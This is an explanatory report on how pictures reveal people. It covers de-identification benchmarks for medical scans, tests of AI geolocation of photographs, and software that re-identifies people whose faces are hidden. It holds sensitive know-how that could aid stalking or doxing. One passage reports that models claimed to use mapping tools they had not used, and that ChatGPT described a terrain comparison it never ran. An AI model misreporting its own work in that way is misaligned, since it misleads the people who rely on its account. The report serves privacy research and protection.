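An overall score can hide this kind of failure, as the largest public test shows. In 2024 the US National Cancer Institute and its partners ran a challenge in which ten teams de-identified 29,660 images from 322 patients, with invented identifiers planted in the metadata and the pixels. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reports overall scores between 97.91 and 99.93 per cent. Those scores cover 581,265 actions, nearly all on metadata. Only 15 involved hiding burned-in text, so a team could fail all 15 and lose less than 0.003 of a percentage point.

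| Team | Overall score | Errors in hiding burned-in text (of 15) | Images altered without need (of 29,471) | Score if each type of action counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.93% | 11 | 7 | 92.39% |
| 6 | 99.92% | 0 | 0 | 99.42% |
| 5 | 99.91% | 0 | 34 | 99.79% |
| 1 | 99.87% | 0 | 32 | 97.24% |
| 3 | 99.08% | 12 | 259 | 90.00% |
| 7 | 97.91% | 8 | 864 | 91.95% |

The winning team, number 2, made errors on 11 of the 15. For this task it had relied on Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, which also did very badly in Chen and colleagues' tests. Of the failed images that Pei and colleagues reproduce, one still shows a date of birth and another still shows half of a patient's name. In a third, the software removed the words "SEMI-UPRIGHT", which describe the patient's position, because it misclassified them as an identifier.

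Four teams made no errors on burned-in text, but there were only 15 cases. A tool that fails 18 per cent of the time would still get through 15 independent cases without an error about once in twenty attempts. Pei and colleagues concede that the sample is too small for firm conclusions and that their scoring greatly underweighted this part of the task.

Using one program to read the text in scans and another to find personal details in it can work well. *A Hybrid AI-based and Rule-based Approach to DICOM De-identification* (2025) describes the entry that scored 99.91 per cent, which used an open-source OCR program and a language model trained to spot personal details. Its developers got better results once they limited the language model to free text and used fixed rules for the structured fields.

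One participant suggested that the software should estimate how likely each item is to be private, so that a person could review the borderline cases. This helps with text the software has found but cannot classify, but not with a name it failed to detect, so a person also has to check some of the images in which the software found nothing private.

New uses of medical images can bypass these checks. *Technical architecture for integrating vision-language models with DICOM viewers* describes a program that sends scans to AI models without automatically checking for burned-in text. Hospitals have to prevent leaks through their own settings and policies.

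### Camera overlays

Security cameras also stamp text on their images, usually a camera number, the time and a place name. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers removed this text before releasing 26,646 images from about 2,800 police cameras in Bengaluru, India. The text was easier to remove because it sits in the corners of the frame. The researchers ran OCR on the four corners, widened each text region by a fixed margin and filled it from the surrounding pixels. They also blurred faces and number plates.

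The researchers call this a "nominal effort" to remove personal information, which is a fair description. The overlays are easy to find in the corners of the frame, but searching only there misses shop names and the lettering on vans. Someone who recognises a shop can work out the location that the overlay gave. The blurring also came after more than 500 student volunteers had worked with the original images.

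### Photographs that blind people send to assistants

Apps such as Be My AI and Seeing AI describe a photograph to a blind user or answer questions about it. The user can't check the frame before sending it, so the photograph may include a bank letter next to the tin of soup they are asking about. Users also often ask about the private content itself. Gurari and colleagues found in 2019 that this was true of 62 per cent of the questions accompanying 1,403 private images in a collection called VizWiz-Priv. If an app covered everything sensitive, blind people couldn't use it to read their post.

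*Beyond Blanket Masking* (Murrugarra-LLerena, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that blacks out only the high-risk text in a photograph. The researchers worked with 1,028 photographs that blind and low-vision people had taken of 16 kinds of private object, from bank statements to pill bottles. All the objects were props. The system finds the object, cuts it out, and tries several rotations until the text is upright. It then reads the text with both an OCR program and a vision-language model, and sorts each piece by type to decide what to black out in the original photograph.

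The researchers decided what is high-risk using a network of 1,718 kinds of personal information drawn from 5,906 news stories about identity theft. A link from one kind to another means that exposure of the first has led to exposure of the second. They ranked the kinds with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, giving more weight to those that had led to larger financial losses. Names, addresses and social security numbers ranked high.

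Two people then rated the masking on a sample of 168 photographs, from 1 (the details are fully exposed) to 5 (fully hidden). The researchers also asked three vision-language models whether the object was in the picture:

| What the system covers | Share of the image covered | Mean rating for hiding details | Object still recognised, mean of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | | 76% |
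| The whole object | 30% | 4.2 | 21% |
| All text found on the object | 8% | 4.0 | 55% |
| High-risk text only | 4% | 3.9 | 65% |

On these averages, selective covering reduces privacy only slightly and preserves a good deal of usefulness. However, a mean rating is a poor guide to safety because a few fully exposed names barely change it. In one photograph, only part of a credit card was in view, and the system failed to recognise the name on it as a name. In another, it missed a name in the middle of a letter's text, and elsewhere it placed black boxes beside the words they should have covered. Some pictures were too blurred for the models to interpret, but a person or image-restoration software could still recover the details. Text may therefore be readable even when OCR fails, including text that someone has pixelated on purpose.

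The risk ranking measures financial loss and leaves out embarrassment and fear, a gap the researchers acknowledge. The system treats a pregnancy test box as low-risk and leaves it visible, though some users may want to hide it from strangers more than anything else. It also leaves a local newspaper uncovered. That is reasonable if the threat is identity theft, but the newspaper's title may reveal the town to someone trying to find the person who took the picture.

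Covering less of an object helps only if the assistant can then answer the question. For the pill bottles, the models classed fewer than 5 per cent of the questions as answerable, probably because many of the photographs were too blurred. The researchers suggest covering the whole object in such cases, because the user loses almost nothing and a name on the label might still be recoverable.

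## Working out where a picture was taken

Even if the parent covers every word in the football photograph, the surroundings are still visible. Trees, houses, road surfaces and church towers vary around the world, and someone who recognises the differences may be able to work out where the parent stood. *Geolocation* here means using a picture's visible content, rather than the GPS coordinates in its file, to find where it was taken. Journalists who check pictures from wars do this by comparing the scene with maps and satellite images. The work used to take training and patience, but general-purpose vision-language models can now do much of it.

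### From region to street

An analyst usually starts with vegetation, light and terrain, which suggest a climate and so a range of possible regions. The language on signs, the side of the road cars drive on and the style of the houses then suggest a country or part of one. Finally, small local features, such as an unusual bollard or the layout of a junction, distinguish the street from similar ones.

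In October 2026 Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, presented GeoTrace, a test of how well commercial models can do this, and examined the reasoning that one model, Gemini-3-Flash, wrote out on the way to its answers. They counted the kinds of clue it mentioned for pictures it had placed precisely and for pictures it had placed only roughly:

| Placed within 1 km | Placed within 200 km |
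|---|---|
| Signs, 69.2% of pictures | Type of environment, 79.7% of pictures |
| Small street fittings, 65.7% | Plants, 75.4% |
| Architecture, 55.9% | Climate, 75.4% |
| Road infrastructure, 54.5% | Terrain, 48.3% |
| Language or script, 32.9% | Style of homes, 19.5% |

Road infrastructure is in the left-hand column because the colour of a kerb or the pattern of a crossing can vary between cities. Road markings follow national rules, so they also suggest a country.

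A rough calculation of area shows why the two lists differ. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, and a circle with a radius of 200 km covers about 126,000 of them. Placing a picture within 200 km therefore narrows the search to about one part in 1,200 of the land, which is worth about 10 bits of information. Going from 200 km to 1 km shrinks the area by a further factor of 40,000, or another 15 bits. Scenery can't provide those 15 bits, because a pine forest looks much the same for hundreds of kilometres.

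Clues that are weak separately can together show where a picture was taken. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the model identified three chain shops in a modern shopping street. Each chain has other branches, but the combination pointed to one district of Austin, Texas.

The counts come from the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached the answer. But two other results support the division. Shi and colleagues found that altering a few small local details in a picture sharply reduced the number of precise hits. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on 1,455 photographs chosen to contain few landmarks and little text. The strongest models got the country right for up to 77.6 per cent of the pictures, with a median error of 893 km.

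### Map cells and image matching

Specialised systems did this work before chatbots could. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the field back to Im2GPS, a 2008 system that worked by matching. Such a system searches a large collection of photographs with known coordinates for the one most similar to the new picture, then returns that photograph's location. In 2016, PlaNet instead divided the Earth's surface into cells and used a neural network, trained on labelled photographs, to predict which cell a new picture most probably belonged to. A matching system fails where nobody has contributed photographs, and a cell system can be no more precise than the size of its cells.

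Published scores for both kinds have been too high. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that in four of five standard test sets, between 56 and 98 per cent of the pictures came from photographers whose other work was in the training or matching data. One person's pictures tend to share a camera, habits and places, so a system can score well by recognising the photographer.

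In a test on 4,536 Flickr photographs, the researchers removed other pictures by the same photographers from the collection that matching systems use. GeoRanker, the best of these systems, placed 12.1 per cent of the test photographs within 1 km, compared with 25.1 per cent when the researchers instead removed the same number of images at random. General-purpose models don't use the collection, so their results did not change. Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 24.3 per cent within 1 km and GPT-6.1-Sol 17.2 per cent.

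For 568 of the test pictures, the closest match came from the same photographer. A simple matching system placed 78 per cent of these within 1 km of where they were taken, but only 5 per cent when it had to use the closest match by somebody else. A family whose old holiday album is public, with locations attached, may therefore have supplied the reference data for locating its next picture, even if it strips the coordinates from that one.

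### How to score a guess

Researchers report three main measures, and each hides something.

The *median distance error* is the distance from the true location within which half of a system's guesses fall. It describes a typical guess but doesn't show how far off the worst ones are. Gemini-3-Flash had a median error of 9.2 km in the GeoTrace test but a mean error of 521 km, because a minority of its guesses were in the wrong country or on the wrong continent.

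The *share within 1 km* better reflects the risk to a person in the picture. Researchers often call this "street level", which overstates the precision, since a circle of that radius covers 3.1 square kilometres and may contain a hundred streets.

The third measure comes from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of Google Street View scenes. Researchers at Stanford worked out its scoring rule from play in 2024. A guess that is *d* kilometres off scores 5000·exp(−*d*/1492.7), so a perfect guess earns 5,000 points and the score falls towards zero with distance:

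| Error | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 5000 × exp(−0.0003) | 4,998 |
| 5 km | 5000 × exp(−0.0033) | 4,983 |
| 37 km | 5000 × exp(−0.0248) | 4,878 |
| 200 km | 5000 × exp(−0.1340) | 4,373 |
| 2,000 km | 5000 × exp(−1.3399) | 1,309 |

The rule separates a guess in the right country from one on the wrong continent, which suits a game, but it barely reflects the differences that matter for privacy. A guess that is 0.5 km off scores only 15 points more than one that is 5 km off, although the second leaves a hundred times as much ground to search. Even a guess that is 37 km off, enough to mistake one city for another, loses less than 3 per cent of the points.

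The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), by fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), reports a test on ten photographs that colleagues had taken in ten countries. ChatGPT had the lowest median error of the six products, 0.39 km, but it missed three of the ten places by more than 25 km. GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao made fewer large errors and so had higher total game scores. The test can't rank the products, because it used only ten pictures and a single run.

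The investigative group Bellingcat devised a second score to deal with the problem. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) uses a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, on which reducing an error from 5 km to 500 m counts as much as reducing it from 500 km to 50 km.

### Three tests from autumn 2026

The largest of three recent tests is in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, which treats geolocation as one of the skills of a military intelligence analyst. The test used 6,000 photographs with precise location tags from a public Flickr collection, spread across the continents, and excluded pictures that nobody could place, such as close-ups and drawings. The models answered from the image alone, without metadata, web search or other tools.

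| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights, Chinese) | 385 km | 16.7% |

Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 placed 1.7 times as many pictures within 1 km. Comparing only the medians would miss this difference, which matters to someone worried about their address being found.

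Old Flickr photographs may be in a model's training data, so a good score could reflect memorization. Anthropic checked this with another set of images from after the models' training data ended and found a similar spread of results.

Bellingcat avoided the problem by using 52 photographs that had never appeared on the internet, some chosen to be hard to locate. Postma and Ramalho asked each model for one set of coordinates. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least ten of the 52 pictures within 1 km, and the best placed more than half within 25 km.

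That is much better than the results of the group's earlier rounds. The Global Investigative Journalism Network republished the results of a 2025 round in which two versions of GPT-5 placed a Dutch beach in France and only one product, Google's AI Mode, named the right town, Noordwijk.

For their GeoTrace test, Shi and colleagues collected 525 ordinary outdoor photographs, of the kind that people post without thinking of them as revealing. The pictures showed natural, urban and residential scenes and people, and came from five sources, including 46 taken by members of the group. The researchers removed famous landmarks and anything that gave the location directly, first with software and then by eye. The models could search the web. Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7 per cent of the pictures within 1 km and 58.5 per cent within 25 km, for less than 20 US cents a picture. GPT-5-mini placed 17.0 per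 cent within 1 km and 48.4 per cent within 25 km.

### Why the figures do not compare

| | Anthropic | Bellingcat | GeoTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 6,000 from Flickr | 52, never published | 525, mostly from public collections |
| Selection | Impossible pictures removed | Some hard pictures included | Landmarks and direct statements of place removed |
| Web search | No | Varied by product | Yes |
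| Within 1 km, best result | 23.7% | At least 10 of 52 (19%) for several models | 25.7% |
| Median error, best result | 37.0 km | Not the main measure | 9.2 km |

The table doesn't show that Gemini-3-Flash is better than Mythos Preview at locating pictures, although its median error is a quarter as large. Gemini-3-Flash could search the web and was tested on different pictures. Removing landmarks made the GeoTrace test harder, while keeping shop signs and excluding badly labelled pictures made it easier. About 60 per cent of GeoTrace's pictures came from two older Flickr collections, which may have been in the models' training data.

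How researchers run a model matters as much as which model they use. GPT-5-mini placed 7.6 per cent of the GeoTrace pictures within 1 km when asked directly and 17.0 per cent under the researchers' own method. Anthropic's figures come from models without tools, so they are likely to be lower than the same models would reach with search.

Bellingcat's sample is also small, so its ten hits out of 52 are consistent with a true rate of about 11 to 32 per cent, a range that includes the best results of both other tests. Jin and colleagues' much higher figure, 40.2 per cent within half a kilometre, comes from another set of pictures.

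The median error depends a lot on the pictures used in the test. Mythos Preview's median error of 37.0 km was Anthropic's best result. In a 2025 test, ordinary internet users with no special training had a median error of 37.2 km, but the pictures in that test all came from California, so anyone who recognised the state was already within a few hundred kilometres.

### "Approaching superhuman"

Anthropic concludes from a comparison with GeoGuessr players that the best models are now "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". In 458 competitive matches, the median error was 151 km for players in the top division (the best 0.01 per cent), 174 km for the next division and 1,714 km for the mid-level Gold Division. Both Mythos models had lower errors than all three groups.

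The human players never saw Anthropic's pictures. They played on Street View scenes, where they could turn round and move along the road, so they had more to go on than a single frame, which makes the models' result more impressive. On the other hand, Street View scenes come from roads, often rural ones with nothing distinctive in view, while people who upload photographs to Flickr tend to photograph things worth looking at. Players in a match are also racing an opponent, so their results show what an expert can do quickly rather than what an investigator could do with a few days and a satellite map.

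Bellingcat's investigators, who are of that second kind, reached a more cautious conclusion. Some models were very good at finding the general area, and faster than a person under certain conditions, but none was close to perfect at finding the exact spot. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a model can have a median error of 37 km and still be unable to narrow a location down to the last few hundred metres. The models are better than almost anyone at quickly guessing the region, and they find the right neighbourhood for about one outdoor picture in four, but no test has shown them matching a patient specialist on the precise position.

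The two findings matter differently to investigators and to people in hiding. An investigator needs to know that a particular answer is right, so a tool that finds the right neighbourhood one time in four only supplies leads. A person in hiding is more exposed, because one correct answer may be enough to find them. If a model has a 23.7 per cent chance of placing each picture within 1 km, and the results are independent, the chance that it places at least one of ten pictures that closely is 1 − 0.763¹⁰, or about 93 per cent. Results for pictures from one album are not independent, and the pursuer will not know which answer is correct, but that is easier to judge when the guesses for several pictures cluster around one town.

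### From a place to a person

A location is an indirect identifier until something ties it to somebody. The tie may be a home, a routine or a time.

DoxBench, a test that Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, introduced in April 2025, was an early attempt to measure this risk instead of general skill. The researchers took 500 photographs with iPhones in six parts of California, staging more than a hundred scenes with themselves as the subjects. They sorted the pictures by what a location would reveal:

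- a recognisable person in a public place, where the risk passes once the person moves on;
- a home or its immediate surroundings with nobody identifiable in view, where the risk lasts as long as the household lives there;
- a recognisable person at home, which combines the two.

The threshold comes from California's privacy law, which treats a location as sensitive if it places somebody within a radius of 1,850 feet (about 564 metres). Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, located 19.7 per cent of the pictures to within that distance, and GPT-5, added in a later version of the paper, located 17.4 per cent. The 268 untrained people given the same task, with internet access, located 6.0 per cent. The models did worse on pictures of homes than on pictures of public places, by about 11 percentage points, probably because a suburban front garden has fewer distinctive features than a shopping street.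 This is somewhat reassuring, because pictures of homes are the more harmful ones to locate, but the models and methods are now old.

How far a location narrows the candidates depends on how many people live there. For illustration, the assumed densities here are 60 inhabitants per square kilometre for a village and its surrounding fields, and 10,000 for a dense city district. A circle with a radius of 1 km covers 3.14 square kilometres, while a circle with California's legal radius covers almost exactly 1 square kilometre.

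| | Village | City district |
|---|---|---|
| Residents within 1 km | About 190 | About 31,400 |
| Residents within 564 m | About 60 | About 10,000 |
| Bits needed to single out one resident within 1 km | 7.6 | 14.9 |
| Nine-year-olds within 1 km, if they are 1% of residents | About 2 | About 310 |

The same location estimate identifies a child more easily in the village than in the city. In the village, the location and the child's apparent age leave two candidates, and hair colour could be enough to tell them apart. In the city they leave 310, and a viewer needs another clue, such as a club shirt or a school uniform, to narrow the search. A picture that an urban family could publish safely may therefore be a risk for a rural family. Even an estimate that is several kilometres off may lead a viewer to the right village if there is no other nearby.

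The table counts residents, but the people in a picture may live elsewhere. The football match, for example, may be an away game. If a picture shows somebody's own front door, the number of neighbours hardly matters, because anyone who reaches the right street can recognise the house.

Less distinctive pictures can also help locate someone if they show a routine. Luo and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a morning coffee, which may show where someone goes every day. Repeated photographs from the same café, or from a team's weekly training session, show where to find a person next week, not just where they were once. In its separate test on text, Anthropic used a similar rule to establish where people lived. It found the small cluster of points from which each user had sent the most messages and treated its centre as their home.

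That test also shows how much a caption can add. Anthropic gave models a week of anonymous posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users, taken from a 2010 collection, and asked where they lived. At least one model placed 135 of them, or 8 per cent, within 1 km of home. Seventy per cent of those 135 had mentioned something like a campus building, a venue or a street. Another 13 per cent had mentioned only things like local teams, transit lines and broadcasters, or had written in a local dialect. Anthropic attributed the rest mostly to luck, and some hits in the picture tests are probably luck too.

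Time is the third link, because a viewer who knows when a picture was taken can use a work rota to find out who was there. The image itself is a poor guide to the time, however. In Wasi and colleagues' test, which used shadows, snow and the state of the vegetation among other cues, the best model from 2025 got the time of day right for 33.7 per cent of the pictures. Newer models may do better, but an estimate is seldom needed, since the date of the post is usually visible and the caption often includes a phrase such as "this morning".

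People have come to harm this way without any help from AI. Shi and colleagues cite a stalker who worked out where a victim was from the reflection in her eyes in a selfie. Luo and colleagues included reflections in car bodies and glass because of that case, and those were the hardest pictures for the models. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* lists identification, tracking and threats that fall mainly on women among the risks of AI geolocation. A former partner who already knows which county a family moved to can quickly rule out most wrong answers.

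### Where the guesses fail

Every picture in the GeoTrace test shows an outdoor scene, and Anthropic's claim covers only outdoor photographs. A picture of a birthday party in a living room is probably much harder to place, but it may still be possible, because a plug socket can suggest the country and a window may show the street. No comparably large test has measured how often indoor pictures can be placed.

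Models also locate pictures more accurately in some regions than in others. Qian and colleagues tested 13 models on 310 pictures whose locations were known to street level, taken from videos in which people explain how they found a location. The models scored up to 42.7 per cent better on the pictures from YouTube, mostly of Europe and America, than on those from Bilibili, a Chinese platform. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, but *GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) summarises several other studies with similar findings, including large losses of accuracy in Africa and guesses biased towards richer countries and well-known cities.

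The people in a picture can mislead a model too. Niccoli and colleagues digitally inserted a person into 329 scenes with known coordinates, varying apparent race, gender and clothing to make 28 versions of each scene. When the person's apparent origin did not fit the region, accuracy in identifying the continent fell by 16 to 47 per cent, depending on the model. A tourist is therefore probably harder to place than a local in the same spot. The editing also changed the backgrounds slightly, but the researchers' checks suggest that this explains only part of the fall. The models relied on landmarks where there were any and on the face where there were none. The study tested specialised systems and freely downloadable models, so the size of the effect in the strongest commercial models is unknown.

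AI models can misplace a picture even when it contains clear clues. Anthropic describes a photograph of a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town. Mythos 5 placed it correctly, but Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 fixed on a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet then answered Wellington and Opus answered Melbourne. In the Chinese fact-checkers' test, the picture they had rated easiest showed a Los Angeles street with a legible bus stop and a landmark building. It was only the seventh easiest of ten for the software, because Gemini put it in Japan. The easiest for the software was a picture from Spain that the fact-checkers had rated moderately difficult, which every product placed to within 1 km. A publisher's own sense of which pictures are hard to place is therefore a poor guide to whether software can locate them.

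Web search corrects some of these errors and reinforces others. Qian and colleagues found that it improved street-level answers by an average of 6.5 per cent but did not reliably help to name the country in pictures with few clues, where GPT-4o's score fell by 13.2 per cent. A plausible reason, according to 澎湃新闻, is that searching after a wrong first guess tends to turn up more material that supports it. Its fact-checkers also found that models reported using mapping tools when they had not. ChatGPT described a three-dimensional terrain comparison, then later replied that it had never run it.

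Coordinates look equally exact whether they are 50 metres off or on the wrong continent, and a fluent explanation can accompany either. Bellingcat asked the models for a single set of coordinates, which left little room to express doubt, although GeoSeer declined to answer for four of the 52 pictures. Investigators can check an answer against other evidence before acting on it. An angry stranger may act without checking, and the people who live at the wrong address then face the consequences.

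## Recognising a person by clothing, belongings and setting

A viewer can learn from a picture's location where the football match took place, but not which of the 14 players is which. To identify a player, the viewer can compare them with other pictures of the same child. Hiding the face makes this harder, but the child's clothes, belongings, build and surroundings are still visible.

### The argument against hiding faces alone

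The argument has three premises:

1. A picture identifies someone if a viewer can link any detail in it to a record of that person.
2. Hiding the face removes one such detail.
3. The other details stay in the picture, and a viewer can link some of them.

A picture can identify people whose faces are hidden, because one detail linked to a person is enough to re-identify them. A light blur may also leave the face recognisable. Whether a viewer can link the remaining details depends on the records available. For clothes and belongings, the record is usually another photograph, so the practical question is how often a person or a program can match someone without a visible face to other photographs of them.

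Even if the argument succeeds, hiding a face may still stop many viewers from recognising the person, and the experiments give some idea of which viewers.

### Photo albums with the heads blacked out

The best-known experiment, reported in *Beyond Frontal Faces* (Zhang, Paluri and colleagues, 2015), used a collection called People In Photo Albums, which the researchers assembled at Facebook and the University of California, Berkeley. It contains 37,107 photographs of 2,356 people from public Flickr albums, with the people labelled by number rather than name. Annotators marked the heads of people who appeared at least twice in an album, including those with their backs to the camera.

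Only about half of these people had a clear frontal face. Facebook's face recognition system on its own identified 46.7 per cent of the people in the test pictures. The researchers added a program that looked at the whole body and 107 others, each trained on one pose of part of the body, such as the legs of someone walking sideways. Accuracy rose to 83.1 per cent. Software can often recognise people photographed from behind, and a tool that blurs faces does not protect them because it finds no face to blur.

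*Faceless Person Recognition* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) used the same collection to imitate a social network. Each person had about ten tagged pictures, in which someone had linked the person's head to a profile, and the software had to name people in untagged pictures. It used 17 sets of features, which a neural network extracted from the head, the body and the whole scene. The researchers then hid the heads, with either a blur like YouTube's or a solid box, and retrained the software on the altered pictures.

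| Head in the picture | Tagged pictures from the same event | Tagged pictures from other days |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 91.5% | 47.4% |
| Blurred | 86.7% | 28.8% |
| Blacked out | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| Always guessing the commonest person | 1.04% | 4.65% |

At the same event, a black box over the whole head lowered the software's accuracy by only 10.6 percentage points. People wore the same clothes in the tagged and untagged pictures and were often in the same room or field, so the software could still match those. Across days, the black box removed more than two-thirds of its accuracy. Most of the accuracy at the same event therefore came from clothing and setting. The 14.7 per cent that remained across days probably came partly from each person's build, which was still visible, and from clothes that people wore on more than one day.

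With an average of 1.25 tagged pictures per person instead of ten, the software still identified 57.3 per cent of the people with blacked-out heads at the same event.

The same group's follow-up, *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2017), compares recognition from the whole body with recognition from the face. A program that used a crop of the whole body, including the head, identified 69.6 per cent of people in the easy version of the test but 20.4 per cent when the photos being matched were taken on different days. A specialised face recogniser fell only from 68.1 to 61.5 per cent. Faces change slowly, so hiding them does much more to prevent matches with pictures from other months and years than with pictures from the same afternoon.

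The setting was a weak cue for telling people apart. Treating the whole photograph as a scene gave 27.1 per cent accuracy, and adding scene features to the head and body features raised accuracy from 91.14 to 91.16 per cent. A setting is more useful as a clue to the place and time, which can lead a viewer to a fixture list or a home address.

These figures may overstate or understate what such software can do. The software always chose from a closed list that included the right person, and people had marked every head for it. The same-event test also included photographs taken one after another. Comparing tiny, blurred copies of the heads pixel by pixel got a third of the answers right in an equivalent test, so some of the 91.5 per cent reflects near-duplicates. However, real albums also contain many near-duplicates, and the neural network was a 2012 design that newer ones have long surpassed.

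### Newer tests with hidden faces

Researchers now usually report *rank-1 accuracy*, which is how often the top match is the right person. For example, software might compare 100 pictures of players with hidden faces against a collection of captioned team photographs, sorting the photographs for each player by how similar the people look. If the top photograph shows the right player in 80 of the 100 cases, rank-1 accuracy is 80 per cent. A correct match in second place counts as a failure, although anyone reading down the list would see it.

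In *Generative Video Anonymization* (2026), Chen, Thaqi and colleagues tested whether programs could still match people after software replaced only their faces. They took 50 short clips from a public video collection and gave the people in them computer-generated faces. Several programs then tried to match people at the start of the original clips to people at the end of the edited ones. This imitates an attacker who has an unedited picture from the same occasion, such as another parent's photo of a sports match.

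| What the program compares | Rank-1 accuracy, original video | Rank-1 accuracy, faces replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 98.4% | 22.4% |
| Clothing and body | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Body, hair and face, trained to ignore clothing | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| Gait | 83.0% | 76.6% |

Random guessing would score about 2 per cent. With the new faces, the face recogniser failed most of the time, but the program that compares clothing and body did about as well as before, as its small rise is within the margin of error. The program trained to ignore clothing did just as well, presumably by using build and hair. This does not show that it could recognise someone in a new outfit, because nobody changed clothes in the middle of a clip.

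The clothing-and-body program seems able to match many people from colour and outline alone. It still matched 78.7 per cent of them when the researchers blurred each person from head to foot, but only 24.5 per cent when they replaced the whole person with a generated one.

The clothing-and-body program did much worse on a second set of clips, which the researchers recorded with camera glasses in the Belvedere Museum in Vienna. It matched only 29.4 per cent of people in the unedited video, and replacing the faces did not change that figure. The camera moved with the wearer's head and visitors came and went, so the end of a clip probably often showed different people from the start. The 97.5 per cent therefore applies to steady footage that follows one person for a few seconds, which is roughly what a parent records when filming their own child from the touchline.

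For *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire*, Sedighi Moghaddam, Anvari and colleagues (2024) collected about 500 hours of surveillance footage, mostly from a university, shops and a mosque in Iran. Blurring the faces lowered matching accuracy only slightly. Even among people whose faces were clearly visible, a program that compared whole bodies did better than a face recognition program, because faces in such footage are small, badly lit and often turned away.

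Police already use software of this kind. Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non biometric attributes* describes Track, which the American company Veritone sells to police forces and universities. It follows people across videos by hair, body size, clothing and accessories, and Veritone advertises that it does so without personally identifiable information. That may satisfy a law written about faces, but it is an odd claim for a tool meant to find the same person again.

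### One named picture can name the others

A publisher usually checks pictures one at a time, but a viewer can compare all of them. To test what this adds, Oh and colleagues hid a person's head in one picture, left it visible in others, and gave the software tagged pictures only from different days. The software was right about 15 per cent of the time when it judged the picture with the hidden head on its own, and 39 per cent of the time when it could also use the other untagged pictures. That is not far below its 47.4 per cent with the head in full view.

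The name reaches the hidden head in stages:

1. The software compares the person with the hidden head to everyone else in the same album, and finds someone with the same clothes and build whose face is visible.
2. It compares that visible face with the tagged pictures from other days and finds a name.
3. It gives the name to the person in the first picture as well.

A person can be matched by clothing across pictures from the same day and by face across pictures from different days. When the researchers blacked out every head, including those in the tagged pictures, this linking added almost nothing. If a publisher covers a child's face in 39 pictures but misses it in one more, that picture can therefore link the other 39 to the child's face or name.

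The same applies to video. Tracking software links sightings of a person across frames, mostly by position and appearance. If the blur slips for a single frame as the child turns round, the face in that frame is linked to all the others in the track. A viewer can make the same link without special software by pausing the video.

Searching with several pictures of a person also helps, even when none of them is good. In the Iranian footage, one program placed the right person among its first five matches 65 per cent of the time when it searched with one picture, and 95 per cent when it combined several pictures of the same person. A second program improved from 73 to 96 per cent. The top match was correct hardly more often, so the gain would mostly help someone willing to look through a shortlist. The researchers' annotators worked in much this way, using software that ranked possible matches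 by similarity and by the time between sightings. They consistently found the right person among the first ten.

Someone other than the publisher may post the named picture. If 20 parents took photographs at the match and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of posting one that names the child, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Oh and colleagues concluded that people are better off making sure that no tagged picture of them exists from the same event than blacking out their heads in every picture from it. In their results, a blacked-out head with tagged pictures from the same event was easier to name (80.9 per cent) than a visible face with tagged pictures from other days (47.4 per cent). Face recognition has improved a great deal since 2016, so a careful family would now take both precautions.

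The link can also be through somebody else. If a tagged photograph shows the child's father holding the dog, and the dog appears next to an unnamed child in the football photograph, a viewer has good reason to look at the father's family. In *From Privacy Chains to ChainShield*, Liu, Le and Carlsson use the term "privacy chains" for cases where someone combines an AI model's answers about several pictures and learns something sensitive that no single answer gave away.

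### The red boots and the dog

The red boots distinguish their wearer in every picture from that afternoon. They remain useful for longer than an outfit, because a child may wear the same boots all season and could still be recognised by them at next month's match. A dog can link pictures taken years apart, including family pictures that have nothing to do with football.

The experiments probably understate this kind of risk. They average over whole bodies, most of them in ordinary clothes, and do not measure how much easier it is to find a person when a distinctive object reappears. A program that compares overall appearance may give little weight to a pair of boots because they take up few pixels, but a person who knows the child will notice them at once.

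People can recognise someone they know from very little. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) describes how friends use hairstyle, clothing and physique to recognise somebody whose face is not visible. Its researchers treat this as an advantage, and designed a tool that alters a face just enough to defeat recognition software while letting friends enjoy the photograph. The tool does not stop a relative under a no-contact order from recognising the person.

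Aufschläger and colleagues built a system that changes the appearance of a person's whole body but keeps their build and pose, so that the pictures remain useful. When the researchers searched the edited pictures with unedited ones of the same people, software put the right person first 16.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.4 per cent before the editing. The researchers acknowledge that acquaintances may still recognise people by build and pose.

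For the football photograph, the parent could crop out the dog and cover or recolour the boots with generated content. The parent would have to make the same change in every picture of the match. If the boots are blue in one photograph and red in the next, a viewer can still match the child by position, socks and build, and can tell that someone tried to hide the boots.

### Clothes change, and many people dress alike

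Clothing can be a poor way to recognise someone, because people change it every day and thousands of them own the same coat.

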